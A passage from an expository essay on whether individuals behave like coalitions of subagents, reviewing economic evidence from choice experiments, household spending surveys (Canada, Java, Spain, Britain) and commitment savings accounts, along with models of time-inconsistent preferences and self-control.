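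Here, a consumer counts as "random" if the proportions in which it buys goods don't depend on prices, and this includes one kind of coalition. Cherchye and colleagues describe a household in which Ann or Bob does the weekly shopping, with equal chances. Ann always buys two units of cereal for each unit of milk, and Bob does the reverse. The household counts as random even though each of them has a clear preference. So failing to reject randomness does not show that a person has no preferences. Rejecting it is evidence against this kind of turn-taking, but not against turn-taking between subagents who respond to prices.

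Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, compared the same people's choices in an experiment and in a supermarket. They used 24 months of meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China, who also made 22 choices like those in the Dutch experiment. The mean score was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but individuals' scores in the two settings were uncorrelated. Using the shuffling test, they could reject randomness for 77 per cent of people in the experiment and 23 per cent in the supermarket. People who passed in the experiment were no more likely than the others to pass in the supermarket.

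This makes it hard to treat the score as a measure of how unified a person is, since a unified person should be unified in both settings. Scores on similar tasks were correlated, however. Another 302 customers divided money between two risky accounts, money between themselves and a stranger, and a budget between ham and tomatoes. The correlations between their scores on these tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.41.

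Chen and colleagues also checked whether preferences switch with circumstances. They scored each customer's mealtime purchases, then the purchases from other times, and then both together. On average, the combined score was 0.035 below the lower of the two separate scores, compared with 0.030 when they split the purchases at random. Splitting purchases into spring and autumn also produced a larger gap than a random split (0.012 compared with 0.009), but they found no clear difference between working days and other days. Tastes seem to vary with the time of day and the season, but this explains only a small part of the inconsistency, and even a single agent could want different food at different times.

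### Error or two preferences taking turns

To separate mistakes from switching, researchers need to see the same person choose from the same menu many times. *Dual random utility maximisation* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2018) models a person with two rankings, one of which determines each choice. In the simplest case, each ranking's chance of being used is the same for every menu. Manzini and Mariotti show that such a person never chooses more than two different options from any one menu, however often they face it. If an option's share of choices differs between two menus, and is below 100 per cent in both, the person never chooses it when the menus are combined.

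In *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, Masatlioglu and Vu (2025) combine a deliberate system with an automatic one. The deliberate system has a ranking and always picks the best option. The automatic system picks at random, with chances proportional to a weight w for each option, which may reflect how familiar or eye-catching it is. If the deliberate system is in control with probability α, the chance of choosing option x from a menu is

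(1 − α) × w(x) / (sum of the weights on the menu), plus α if x is the best option on the menu.

With α at zero, this becomes the Luce model, a standard model of noisy choice. The table compares the three models for a diner who orders repeatedly. In the first, the diner follows the ranking "ramen, fish, salad" 70 per cent of the time and "salad, fish, ramen" the rest of the time. The Luce model gives the dishes weights of 49, 21 and 9. In the dual-system model, the deliberate system prefers ramen, then fish, then salad, and controls the choice 40 per cent of the time, while the automatic system gives all dishes equal weight.

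| Menu | Two rankings | Luce noise | Dual system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramen, fish | 70%, 30% | 70%, 30% | 70%, 30% |
| Fish, salad | 70%, 30% | 70%, 30% | 70%, 30% |
| Ramen, salad | 70%, 30% | 84%, 16% | 70%, 30% |
| Ramen, fish, salad | 70%, 0%, 30% | 62%, 27%, 11% | 60%, 20%, 20% |

The three explanations predict different choices from the full menu. If two rankings take turns, the diner never orders fish, because neither ranking puts it first. Under Luce noise, the diner still orders fish, and the odds of ramen against fish stay at 7 to 3. In the dual-system model, those odds rise to 3 to 1. Twenty meals would be informative, because someone who orders fish a fifth of the time has only about a 1 per cent chance of never ordering it in 20 meals.

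Even a clear result would not show that the diner contains two subagents. Manzini and Mariotti point out that the two rankings could belong to one person who is sometimes in a hurry, and the dual-system figures in the table would also fit a single agent who picks at random when not paying attention. The general version of the two-ranking model, in which each ranking's chance of control can vary with the menu, is easier to defend and can accommodate the attraction and compromise effects. It no longer predicts fixed percentages, but it still predicts that the diner orders at most two of the dishes on any menu.

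If the dual-system model is right, the option a person chooses most often can be a poor guide to what they prefer on reflection. Masatlioglu and Vu give an example with four options in which the deliberate system is in control a fifth of the time. The deliberate system's favourite has a weight of 1 in the automatic system, and each of the others has a weight of 3. The person chooses the favourite only 40 per cent of the time against any single rival, but when all four are available, they choose it 28 per cent of the time and each of the others 24 per cent.

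Masatlioglu and Vu fitted their model to the answers of 88 people who made six choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. The model fitted better than a common statistical model with twice as many free parameters. But each person answered each question only once, so the percentages describe the group. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) says that such pooled data can hide differences between people, and that researchers can rarely collect enough repeated choices from each person. The good fit could therefore reflect different tastes among the 88 people instead of two systems within each person.

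### Preferences that run in a circle

The diner's taste, health and cost subagents chose ramen over fish, fish over salad, and salad over ramen by majority vote. If their rankings are fixed, they will repeat this cycle every time. If one subagent, picked at random, decides each meal instead, the diner makes each of those choices only two thirds of the time.

This difference can be tested by adding up the probabilities of the three steps in a cycle. If each choice follows a single ranking, the sum is at most 2, however many rankings take turns, because no ranking can fit all three steps. When majority voting produces a cycle, the sum is 3. With only two rankings and unequal chances of control, even a mild cycle is impossible, because the ranking that has control more often determines which option is chosen more often in every pair.

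In 1954, the mathematician Kenneth May looked for evidence that individuals choose by a majority vote among their own criteria. He asked 62 students to choose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off. The second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. The third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. The first beats the second on intelligence and wealth, the second beats the third on intelligence and looks, and the third beats the first on looks and wealth. Seventeen students' choices followed this cycle, and none followed the reverse. If all 62 had answered at random, about eight would have followed each cycle. This is suggestive evidence for majority voting among criteria, but each student made each choice only once.

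In a 1969 experiment, Amos Tversky had eight people, selected from 18 after a preliminary session, compare each pair of five gambles 20 times. The prizes ranged from 4 to 5 dollars, and a larger prize came with a slightly smaller chance of winning. Some people tended to take the larger prize when the chances were nearly equal but the better chance when the gambles were far apart, which produced cycles. According to *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023), Tversky concluded that at least two of the eight had cycles that sampling error could not explain. One person who ignores small differences in the chances and then looks at the prizes would produce such cycles without any vote among subagents, much as the coat shopper's two criteria produced choices that seemed to need three owners.

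Michel Regenwetter and colleagues challenged this conclusion in 2011. They repeated the experiment with 18 people and re-examined data from Tversky's study and more than 20 others. They argued that researchers had used the wrong test, because someone who switches between rankings can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A most of the time, even though each ranking is transitive. Many of the supposedly intransitive data sets were consistent with such switching. This explanation preserves transitivity but requires giving up the idea that each person has one fixed ranking.

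The dual-system model can also produce cycles, even with only one ranking and some noise. Suppose the deliberate system prefers A to B to C and is in control a quarter of the time, while the automatic system gives A, B and C weights of 5, 9 and 15. The person then chooses A over B 52 per cent of the time, B over C 53 per cent of the time, and C over A 56 per cent of the time.

The Dutch experiment can't settle whether people have cyclic preferences. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) explains that with only two goods, any cycle of three or more choices comes with a direct contradiction between two choices, so testing for transitivity adds nothing. In that paper's data, only 7.7 per cent of violations, on average, depended on intransitivity.

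Practice also seems to reduce cycles. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) studied people who repeatedly chose between lotteries and could decline to choose. At first, 25 per cent violated transitivity in at least one of five sets of three lotteries, but eventually only 12 per cent did. Subagents with fixed rankings and a fixed voting rule would not improve with practice, so at least some of the early cycles were probably mistakes or unsettled preferences. Among the 12 per cent, a person who keeps repeating the same cycle would be much better evidence for voting than one whose cycles keep changing.

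## People living alone and couples: telling one decider from two by their spending

Household spending surveys record how many people live at each address, so economists can check whether purchases alone reveal the number of deciders. They can then apply the same methods to people who live alone.

In the unitary model, a household chooses as one agent with one utility function, either because its members want the same things or because one of them makes all the decisions. In the collective model, each member has their own utility function. The model assumes that they reach an efficient outcome, meaning that no member could be made better off without making another worse off, but it doesn't specify how they reach it. An efficient couple acts as if it maximised a weighted sum of the partners' utilities, where each partner's weight measures their bargaining power.

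If that weight never changed, the couple would be a coalition that buys exactly what a single agent would. But spouses' bargaining power can change. *Decision-making by households* (Hotz, Peet and Thomas, 2010) describes an Indonesian farming household where each member grows a different crop. When the price of one crop rises, whoever grows it could do better alone than before, so the others have to give that person's wishes more weight. This changes what the household buys, apart from any change in what it can afford.

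### The trace that bargaining leaves

To find this effect, economists look at how purchases of each good respond to the price of every other good once the buyer has been compensated. Suppose someone buys 30 cups of tea a month and the price rises by 10 cents. The economist works out what this person would buy with 3 euros more to spend, which is just enough to afford the old basket. If q stands for purchases, p for prices and y for total spending, the compensated response of good i to the price of good j is

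sᵢⱼ = ∂qᵢ/∂pⱼ + qⱼ × ∂qᵢ/∂y.

The first term is the response to the price and the second is the response to the compensation. The table of all these responses is called the Slutsky matrix. For a single utility maximiser it is symmetric, so a small rise in the price of tea raises purchases of coffee by exactly as much as the same rise in the price of coffee raises purchases of tea. This is because there is a lowest cost at which the person can reach any given level of utility, and the amount of tea they buy is the rate at which that cost rises with the price of tea. The effect of the coffee price on tea purchases therefore comes from differentiating the cost with respect to both prices, and the order doesn't matter.

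Now suppose a couple, Maria and Jan, bargain over their spending. When wine gets more expensive, the balance of power moves one step towards Maria. When petrol gets more expensive, it moves two steps towards her. The price of books has no effect on it. With each step, they buy two more books, one fewer bottle of wine and one less litre of petrol. In each cell below, the first number is the change in what they buy if the balance of power stays fixed, and the second is the change caused by the shift in power.

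| Change in purchases | Books dearer | Wine dearer | Petrol dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | −6 + 0 = −6 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Wine | 2 + 0 = 2 | −5 − 1 = −6 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Petrol | 1 + 0 = 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | −8 − 2 = −10 |

The first numbers are symmetric, but the totals are not. When wine becomes more expensive, the couple buys 4 more books, but when books become more expensive, it buys only 2 more bottles of wine. The second numbers in every column are a multiple of 2, −1, −1, because a gain in Maria's power changes the basket in the same way whatever caused it. They therefore form a matrix of rank one (or zero, if power never shifts). In a household of k people, only relative power matters, so power can shift in k − 1 independent ways. The responses of k efficient bargainers are therefore the sum of a symmetric matrix and a matrix of rank at most k − 1.

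Economists see only the totals, but they can remove the symmetric part by subtracting each cell's mirror image. Call the remaining gap between goods 1 and 2 m₁₂, and so on. For two efficient bargainers, the gaps among any four goods must satisfy

m₁₂m₃₄ − m₁₃m₂₄ + m₁₄m₂₃ = 0.

The test needs at least five goods, because with four or fewer this equation holds for any household that spends its whole budget and responds only to relative prices. Symmetry holds for any such household when there are only two goods, so the Dutch experiment with two accounts could not have used this method.

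The pattern can also distinguish couples who bargain efficiently from couples who don't cooperate. Lechene and Preston (2000), in *Departures from Slutsky Symmetry in Noncooperative Household Demand Models*, analyse spouses who each spend their own income as they think best, given what the other buys. If both contribute to every good they share, the departure from symmetry has rank at most two, rather than at most one for efficient couples. If one of them contributes nothing to some shared goods, the rank is generally higher.

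### Households in Canada and Java

Economists had often found that household purchases violated symmetry, which could mean that consumer theory was wrong or that it did not apply to households. In *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, Browning and Chiappori (1998) used a series of Canadian spending surveys to distinguish between these explanations. They rejected symmetry for two-person households but not for one-person households. They also rejected income pooling for couples, the prediction that purchases depend only on total income and not on who receives it. They could not reject any of the restrictions that the collective model places on couples.

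The comparison with people living alone makes this result persuasive, because poor price data or a badly chosen statistical model could produce false asymmetry, but should have done so for one-person households too. The success of the collective model is less certain, since economists may fail to reject a restriction either because it is true or because their data are too imprecise to show that it is false.

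Hotz and colleagues repeated the comparison in the Purworejo district of Central Java, using 2002 to 2007 data from a survey that followed about 4,500 households. They grouped purchases into ten categories, five of them food. They rejected symmetry for single adults at the 10 per cent level but not at the usual 5 per cent level, and firmly rejected it for all other households. They conclude that single adults behave as one decider, while larger households are not even efficient.

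The detailed results are less clear-cut. Hotz and colleagues also divided the households into four groups and used three tests of whether the asymmetry was simple enough to have come from two people bargaining efficiently.

| Adults in the household | One decider (symmetry) | Two bargainers, Browning and Chiappori's test | Two bargainers, second test | Two bargainers, third test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
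| One | Rejected | Not rejected | Rejected | Not rejected |
| Two | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Not rejected |
| Two, with children | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Three or more | Rejected | Not rejected | Rejected | Not rejected |

In this analysis even single adults fail symmetry, though by much less than any other group. The three tests agree only about couples with children. In two of the tests, households with three or more adults look as if they have no more than two deciders, which Hotz and colleagues interpret as a few members taking charge. The Javanese data therefore support the contrast between one adult and several, but they are weak evidence that couples in general bargain inefficiently.

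### Couples who seem to change their minds

The way a household spreads its spending over time can also reveal that two people are making the decisions. A time-consistent decider has stable tastes and discounts the future at a constant rate. In *Consume now or later?*, Adams, Cherchye and colleagues (2014) looked for such deciders among 2,083 married couples in a Spanish survey from 1985 to 1997, using four consecutive quarters of each couple's spending. They divided the spending into eight categories, such as food, clothing and petrol.

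Only 14 per cent of the couples fitted the model of one time-consistent decider. About 15 per cent of randomly generated spending patterns also fitted, so the model did no better than chance. Among 189 people living alone, the share who fitted was about 14 percentage points higher than among random patterns.

Two people can each be consistent and still form an inconsistent couple. Suppose Maria values spending equally in every year, Jan values each year's spending half as much as the previous year's, and they have equal power. As a couple, they give this year a weight of 1, next year 0.75, the year after 0.625 and the year after that 0.5625. The weight falls by a quarter over the first year but by only a tenth over the last. No constant discount rate fits the couple, although each partner has one. Their purchases also drift towards what Maria likes, because Jan's wishes count for less in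 later years.

When Adams and colleagues allowed the partners to have different discount rates but kept their bargaining power fixed, the model fitted 97.2 per cent of the couples. This model is more permissive, and about 41 per cent of random patterns also fitted it, but the gap is still large. Three quarters of the couples who fitted needed only a small difference between the partners, with quarterly discount factors no more than 0.02 apart. A euro spent next quarter was then worth at most 2 cents more to one partner than to the other.

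The gap makes the model look somewhat better than it is. For each couple who fitted, Adams and colleagues tested the random patterns with differences in patience no larger than the smallest that couple needed. More random patterns would probably have fitted if they had allowed the full range. The survey also doesn't record which partner consumed what, so they could divide most purchases between the partners in whatever way fitted best.

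*Consume now or later?* also tests a model in which both partners are equally patient but renegotiate their shares of power. If they can renegotiate between any two quarters, the model fits 98.4 per cent of couples and 98.7 per cent of random patterns. If they can renegotiate only once, it fits 63 per cent of couples and 67 per cent of random patterns. Neither version fits couples better than random patterns, so the evidence favours the model in which partners differ in patience and keep to their bargain. The abstract of another version of the paper also gives a figure of 98.4 per cent, but for couples who differ in patience.

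Reporting errors could explain why many people living alone also fail the test. Aguiar and Kashaev (2018), in *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, used data from the same Spanish survey. When they assumed the reported purchases were accurate, 84.3 per cent of people living alone failed the test of time consistency. When they allowed people to misreport individual categories, as long as total spending was right on average, they could no longer reject time consistency for people living alone as a group, but they still rejected it for couples. They conclude that the couples' inconsistency comes from combining two people's preferences. Adams and colleagues had also found that allowing for errors in prices or quantities barely improved the results of the model that treats a couple as one decider.

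### From households to minds

The results of these studies of couples also suggest something about what happens inside one person, though the studies themselves draw no conclusion about it. If a person's subagents bargained as spouses do, with bargaining power that changes with prices, people living alone should violate symmetry as couples do. Browning and Chiappori found no sign of this among people living alone in Canada. A couple in which each spouse had two such subagents would also contain four bargainers, so its departure from symmetry could have a rank as high as three, but the Canadian couples' purchases were consistent with a rank of one.

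The inference counts against subagents whose power depends on prices, but prices are less likely to affect bargaining between subagents than between spouses. Prices affect how well each spouse would live if they separated, and subagents can't separate. A subagent's influence might be constant, or it might depend on tiredness, hunger or the time of year. The symmetry test would miss it either way, because it detects only shifts in power that follow prices or total spending.

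Different discount rates were enough to make the Spanish couples look inconsistent over time, even without shifts in power. A person with one patient subagent and one impatient one, each with a fixed share of power, should look inconsistent for the same reason. The Spanish results for people living alone count against this kind of coalition, which the symmetry test would miss, so they are more relevant to minds than the Canadian results. But they are not strong evidence. Most of the people living alone failed the test for consistency over time until Aguiar and Kashaev allowed for misreporting, and the same allowance could hide a real conflict between subagents. The sample that Adams and colleagues used also had about eleven times as many couples as people living alone, and a hypothesis is easier to reject for a larger group.

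Two deciders can also happen to spend as one would. Lechene and Preston show that the asymmetry disappears if each of two uncooperative spouses has Cobb–Douglas preferences, which means spending a fixed share of the budget on each good. More generally, Naidoo shows that no test can reject every inefficient household while passing every efficient one without assumptions about the form of people's preferences. A test becomes possible if researchers can observe the partners' relative wealth, their consumption of a shared good, and at least one private good assignable to a particular partner. Men's and women's clothing might serve as private goods for couples, but for subagents researchers would need a theory of which one wanted each purchase.

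The surveys may also have missed conflicts because their categories were too broad. The Spanish data put all food eaten at home in one category, so someone torn between fruit and chocolate could switch from one to the other every month without changing the total much. The Canadian and Javanese studies estimated price responses for whole groups of households, so asymmetries could cancel out in the average if a higher wine price strengthened the cautious subagent in some people and weakened it in others.

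A later study, *A new year, a new you?* (Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, 2019), avoids both problems. Some of the same household economists applied the collective model to 3,645 people in Britain who lived alone and scanned all the groceries they brought home between 2005 and 2011. The economists grouped the food and soft drinks into 85 types and tested each person separately, using 24 to 84 months of purchases.

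The share of calories these people got from healthy foods peaked in January and fell during the year. The median fall between the first and last quarters was about 5 percentage points, as large as the average difference in this share between people of normal weight and obese people.

Cherchye and colleagues model each person as a healthy self, which cares only about healthy foods, and an unhealthy self, which cares only about unhealthy ones. The balance of power between them can change every month. To fit the model, a person's purchases of healthy foods and their purchases of unhealthy foods must each satisfy the revealed-preference conditions separately. Someone who moves from salads in January to cakes in December fits, as long as they choose consistently among salads and consistently among cakes.

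The two-selves model exactly fitted almost 20 per cent of people, nearly twice as many as a model with one self and one utility function. It also had a higher consistency score for about two thirds of people. This is the best evidence from spending data that people who live alone have something like two deciders, and it undermines the inference from the Canadian and Spanish surveys. On average, prices, food budgets, advertising and the weather together explained only about a quarter of the variation in the balance between the selves. If most of the variation has nothing to do with prices, a symmetry test would miss it even with perfect data.

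But the comparison gave the two-selves model an advantage. Cherchye and colleagues classed 34 types of food as healthy and 24 as unhealthy, then drew the line among the other 27 wherever it made the model best fit each person's purchases. The one-self model had no such adjustment. It also had to account for how people divided their money between healthy and unhealthy food, while the two-selves model let that division change freely each month. The healthy and unhealthy selves are thin subagents, so a single agent whose interest in healthy food fades after New Year could make the same purchases. The researchers accept that other models might also explain the data.

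Cherchye and colleagues also found larger unexplained swings in people who described themselves as impulsive, for example by saying they spend money without thinking. That fits a struggle for control better than a harmless taste for variety, although an impulsive person could still be a single agent with unstable tastes. The purchases also don't show that the two selves bargain. They note that because each self cares only about its own foods, the data are equally compatible with selves that cooperate and selves that don't.

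## Savers who lock away their own money: preferences that reverse with time

In 2003 the Green Bank of Caraga, a small rural bank in the southern Philippines, offered some of its customers a savings account that restricted withdrawals. Each customer chose a date or a sum and could not withdraw money until that date arrived or the balance reached that sum, except in emergencies such as a hospital stay. The account paid 4 per cent interest, the same as an ordinary account, so customers got nothing extra for giving up access to their money.

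The British shoppers whose baskets grew less healthy during the year may never have noticed the change. But people who open an account like this one expect to want the money too early, so they lock it away in advance, just as Schelling's alarm-setter expects to want to stay asleep and sets the alarm the night before.

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, designed the account and tested it in an experiment. They surveyed 1,777 current and former customers, whom they had divided at random into three groups. Marketers visited people in the first group, asked them to set savings goals and offered them the new account. A second group got the same visit but heard only about the bank's ordinary accounts, and a third got no visit. Of the 710 people who received the offer, 202 (28 per cent) opened an account.

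After a year, the first group had added an average of 411 pesos (about 8 dollars) more to their savings at the bank than the people who got no visit. That is about four fifths of what they had held at the start, but the result is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the average difference between the first and second groups could easily be chance. Because a few large savers can distort averages, the share of people who increased their savings at all gives a clearer result. It was 5.6 percentage points higher in the first group than in the second. Half of the new accounts still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos, but 109 of the 110 savers whose chosen date had passed left their money where it was.

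A single agent with steady preferences values a menu at the value of its best option, so it gains nothing when such an account removes the other options, and it loses if an unexpected bill makes one of them the best. But the agent might still use the account to keep money from somebody else. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, found that married women with little bargaining power spent an extra 1,457 pesos on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when the bank offered them the account. Some of them may have been protecting the money from their husbands. Single women were at least as likely as married women to open an account, which counts against this explanation, though most single women in the Philippines live with relatives who may also ask for money.

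The survey offers some evidence that savers were guarding against their own later choices. Interviewers asked people to choose between 200 pesos now and a larger sum in a month. About fifteen minutes later, they asked the same question about six months and seven months. About 27 per cent were less patient in the near choice than in the distant one. Women who answered this way were 15.8 percentage points more likely than other women to open the account, a difference again significant only at the 10 per cent level. For men, the difference was small and could be chance. Another 20 per cent were less patient in the distant choice, so many of the answers may be noise.

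### One discounter or two

Suppose a saver can choose between 50 euros on day 10 and 100 euros on day 13. Economists' standard model multiplies the value of a reward by a fixed factor δ for each day of waiting. On day 0 the saver compares 50δ¹⁰ with 100δ¹³, and on day 10 the saver compares 50 with 100δ³. Dividing both sides of the first comparison by δ¹⁰ gives the second, so the saver never changes their mind. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) point out in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* that almost every other way of discounting lets the saver's preference change as the rewards come closer.

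Many psychologists prefer hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward of A after D days is worth A/(1 + kD). With k at 1 per day, the saver on day 0 values the 100 euros at 7.1 and the 50 euros at 4.5, and plans to wait. On day 10 the 50 euros are worth 50 and the 100 euros only 25, so the saver takes the 50. The saver's preference has reversed over time, from the larger, later reward to the smaller, sooner one as it came close.

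When two steady discounters like Maria and Jan share a decision, their joint preferences can reverse in the same way. Suppose a person has a patient subagent with a daily discount factor of 0.9 and an impatient one with a daily discount factor of 0.3, and follows the average of their valuations.

| | On day 0: 50 euros | On day 0: 100 euros | On day 10: 50 euros | On day 10: 100 euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
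| Hyperbolic discounter | 4.5 | 7.1 | 50 | 25 |
| Patient subagent | 17.4 | 25.4 | 50 | 72.9 |
| Impatient subagent | 0.0003 | 0.00002 | 50 | 2.7 |
| Average of the two subagents | 8.7 | 12.7 | 50 | 37.8 |

The patient subagent always prefers the 100 euros, and the impatient one always prefers the 50. Ten days ahead, the impatient subagent values both rewards at almost nothing, so the patient one's preference decides the choice. On day 10, the impatient subagent would lose 47.3 by waiting and the patient one would gain only 22.9, so the person takes the 50 euros.

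The hyperbolic discounter switches to the earlier reward two days before it is due, while the pair switches only in the last day. But a different mix of subagents can match the hyperbolic discounter exactly. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, consider a group of steady discounters whose discount factors, δ, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of δᵗ over that range is 1/(1 + t), which is the hyperbolic formula with k at 1, so no choice between dated rewards could distinguish this group from a single hyperbolic discounter.

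The coalition's preference reverses only because its two subagents return to equal weights each day. Suppose instead that they keep the bargain they made on day 0 and still value every reward as they did then. By day 10 the impatient subagent's weight is 1/59,049 of the patient one's, and the person waits for the 100 euros as planned. Millner and Heal, in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, argue that a group whose members discount differently can be time-consistent, as long as its preferences may depend on the date. They add that revealed preference gives no guidance on whether a group should keep its old bargain or treat every day alike. If the saver is a coalition that returns to equal weights each day, a locked account lets the coalition of day 0 hold the coalition of day 10 to its plan.

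### Why the subagents can't just agree on a discount factor

The two subagents might try to avoid reversals by agreeing on a discount factor between their own and acting as a single agent who always uses it. Jackson and Yariv show the problem with this. The table gives three ways of receiving money over three days and what each is worth to someone who cares only about today, someone who halves the value of money for each day of waiting, and someone who counts every day equally.

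| Payments on days 1, 2 and 3 | Only today counts | Value halves each day | All days count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

The two extreme discounters both prefer the second row to the first, but the discounter halfway between them prefers the first. If the two extreme discounters agreed to use their average discount factor, they would choose the first row even though both prefer the second.

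Jackson and Yariv prove that this problem is general. If a group always follows its members' unanimous preferences, and its ranking of payments never changes when all the payments move further into the future, then it must copy one member's discounting and ignore everyone who discounts differently. A group that adds up its members' valuations follows unanimous preferences, but its ranking can reverse as the payments move further away. Voting doesn't help either, because the majority choices of the three people in the table form a cycle, like those of the diner's three subagents.

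The theorem requires payments spread over several days. When people choose between single rewards, as with the 50 and the 100 euros, subagents could use an average discount factor without overriding a wish they share. But most real saving involves many payments. Jackson and Yariv's *Collective Time Preferences* also applies the result to a single decider with several "personalities", who must be time-inconsistent if those personalities discount the future differently.

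Jackson and Yariv also had participants choose payments for other people, to whom the experimenters had assigned different steady discount factors. Three quarters of the participants showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent. The participants had no temptation to resist, since the money went to others and nobody had to wait for it (tokens of different colours stood for the different dates). Weighing several people's interests was therefore enough to produce the bias. This supports the idea that a coalition's preferences would reverse with time, as the Spanish couples' seemed to, though a single hyperbolic discounter's would too.

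### Five accounts of the same saver

The economist Robert Strotz proposed in 1955 that a person is in effect a different decider each day. Today's self has preferences about next week but can't control what next week's self does. A naive saver doesn't foresee that the later self will disagree and keeps making plans that fail, while a sophisticated saver foresees this and either binds the later self or settles for the best plan that the later self will carry out. Many economists now use a version that David Laibson made popular, in which the saver discounts at a steady rate but also multiplies the value of everything in the future by an extra factor β. If β is 0.4 and there is no other discounting, 100 euros in three days is worth 40 euros today, so the saver takes 50 euros today instead. When both rewards are in the future, the 100 euros is worth 40 and the 50 euros is worth 20, so the saver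 plans to wait for the larger one.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes a person as a population of competing interests, each formed around a reward. The interest in spending wins when its reward is near, and the interest in saving wins at other times. In his account, these interests have a reason to bargain because they will conflict repeatedly. They usually settle on a personal rule, such as never touching the savings, which makes each choice a test case for all later ones.

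The hyperbolic formula shows why such a rule can work. Suppose the saver chooses every day between 50 euros at once and 100 euros three days later. If the saver considers only today's choice, the smaller reward is worth 50 to them now and the larger one 25, so they take the smaller. If today's choice also settles the next 19, the larger rewards are worth 190 in total and the smaller ones 180, so the saver waits. The rule would also work for the patient and impatient subagents in the first table, who need to link only four choices. A single agent who discounts at a steady rate gains nothing from the rule, because they rank every pair of rewards in the series the same way as the first.

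In 1981, Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin compared a person to a firm. In their model, a planner cares about the person's whole life, and a series of doers each care only about the present moment. The doers do all the spending, but the planner can influence them by making them feel guilty, which spoils some of the pleasure of spending, or by imposing rules that take options away. If guilt would spoil too much of that pleasure, the planner prefers a rule such as a locked account.

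In 2006 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine modelled a similar idea as a game between a long-run self and a series of short-run selves. All of them enjoy the same things at any given moment, but only the long-run self cares about the future. It moves first and can change what the short-run self wants, but doing so carries a penalty that depends on the pleasure the short-run self gives up. A single agent would make the same choices if it maximised one total with the penalty for self-control subtracted.

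The last account has no separate selves. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, model one agent who has preferences over menus and dislikes having tempting options on them. The value of a menu A is

V(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y), where x and y range over the options in A.

In this formula, u measures how good an option is apart from temptation, and v measures how tempting it is. The agent chooses the option with the highest u + v. Self-control lowers the agent's utility by the v of the most tempting option minus the v of the chosen option.

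Suppose saving has a u of 10 and a v of 0, and spending has a u of 4 and a v of 4. A locked account, which allows only saving, has a value of 10. If the money is within reach, the agent still saves, because u + v is 10 for saving and 8 for spending, but temptation lowers the value of the menu by 4, to 6. The agent therefore prefers the locked account even though it would save either way. An arrangement that forced the agent to spend would have a value of 4. If the v of spending rises to 8, u + v for spending rises to 12, so the agent spends when the money is within reach, and that menu is worth no more than being forced to spend.

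### Where the accounts agree

The next table applies these numbers to several of the accounts. It assumes that guilt, or control over the short-run self, also costs 4.

| Account | Value if locked | Value if within reach | What the saver does with money within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive selves, later self sure to spend | 10 | 4 | Spends |
| Successive selves, later self likely to spend | 10 | 6 | Spends two times in three |
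| Planner and doers | 10 | 6 | Saves |
| Long-run and short-run selves | 10 | 6 | Saves |
| One agent with a cost of self-control | 10 | 6 | Saves |

Every saver in the table would open the locked account, so opening one can't show how many selves a person has. The last three also match in all the other behaviour shown, although they divide the person differently. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, say that their time-consistent model covers all the behaviour that models of inconsistent selves produce when the number of options and periods is finite. Strotz's saver, who always gives in, corresponds to their agent when self-control becomes too difficult to use.

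The single-agent account achieves this by treating saving with the money locked up and saving with the money within reach as different options. It still rules out some behaviour, because it implies a rule called Set Betweenness. Under this rule, if someone likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then the two menus combined can't be better than A or worse than B. This excludes someone who would rather keep both options open than commit to either. It also excludes someone whose guilt at giving in makes a free choice worse than having to spend.

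The second row of the table sets the chance of spending so that the menu is worth 6. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, cites a proof by Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman that such a match is always possible, so a later self of uncertain weakness can explain any ranking of menus that a cost of self-control explains. To tell these accounts apart, researchers need to know what people do, or expect to do, when they face the temptation.

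### Plans that leave no trace

Records of spending rarely contain this information, because abandoned plans don't show up in purchases. Laura Blow, Martin Browning and Ian Crawford tried to avoid this problem by testing household spending against equations that a sophisticated saver with β below 1 must satisfy. In *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023) prove that the equations are also satisfied by some spending patterns that no such saver would produce. With three periods, any positive amounts of spending pass the test if prices fall throughout and fall proportionally faster at first.

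Researchers can learn more if they see the same person choose from several menus. Suppose a woman chooses between banks A and B each January, and decides in June how much to withdraw. She picks B in the first year, when only A offers an overdraft, and A in the second, when only B offers one. The banks' other options stay the same.

No naive saver would do this unless she were indifferent between the banks. In the second year, she could have followed the same plan at B that she had in the first, but she picked A. That implies she prefers her plan for A to her plan for B, and by the same reasoning her first choice implies the reverse. A sophisticated saver who expects to misuse an overdraft has a good reason for both choices.

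Now suppose the extra option is a scheme for saving her whole balance, and each year she picks the bank that offers it but never uses it. This fits a naive saver, who picks the bank because she plans to use the scheme, then doesn't. A sophisticated saver would foresee that she wouldn't use the scheme, so it could not affect her choice of bank. Echenique and Tserenjigmid turn this reasoning into general tests for the two models. Their tests can show whether a person foresees her own later choices, but not whether she contains two selves, because a single agent for whom self-control takes effort would avoid the overdraft too.

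### A story that people didn't want within reach

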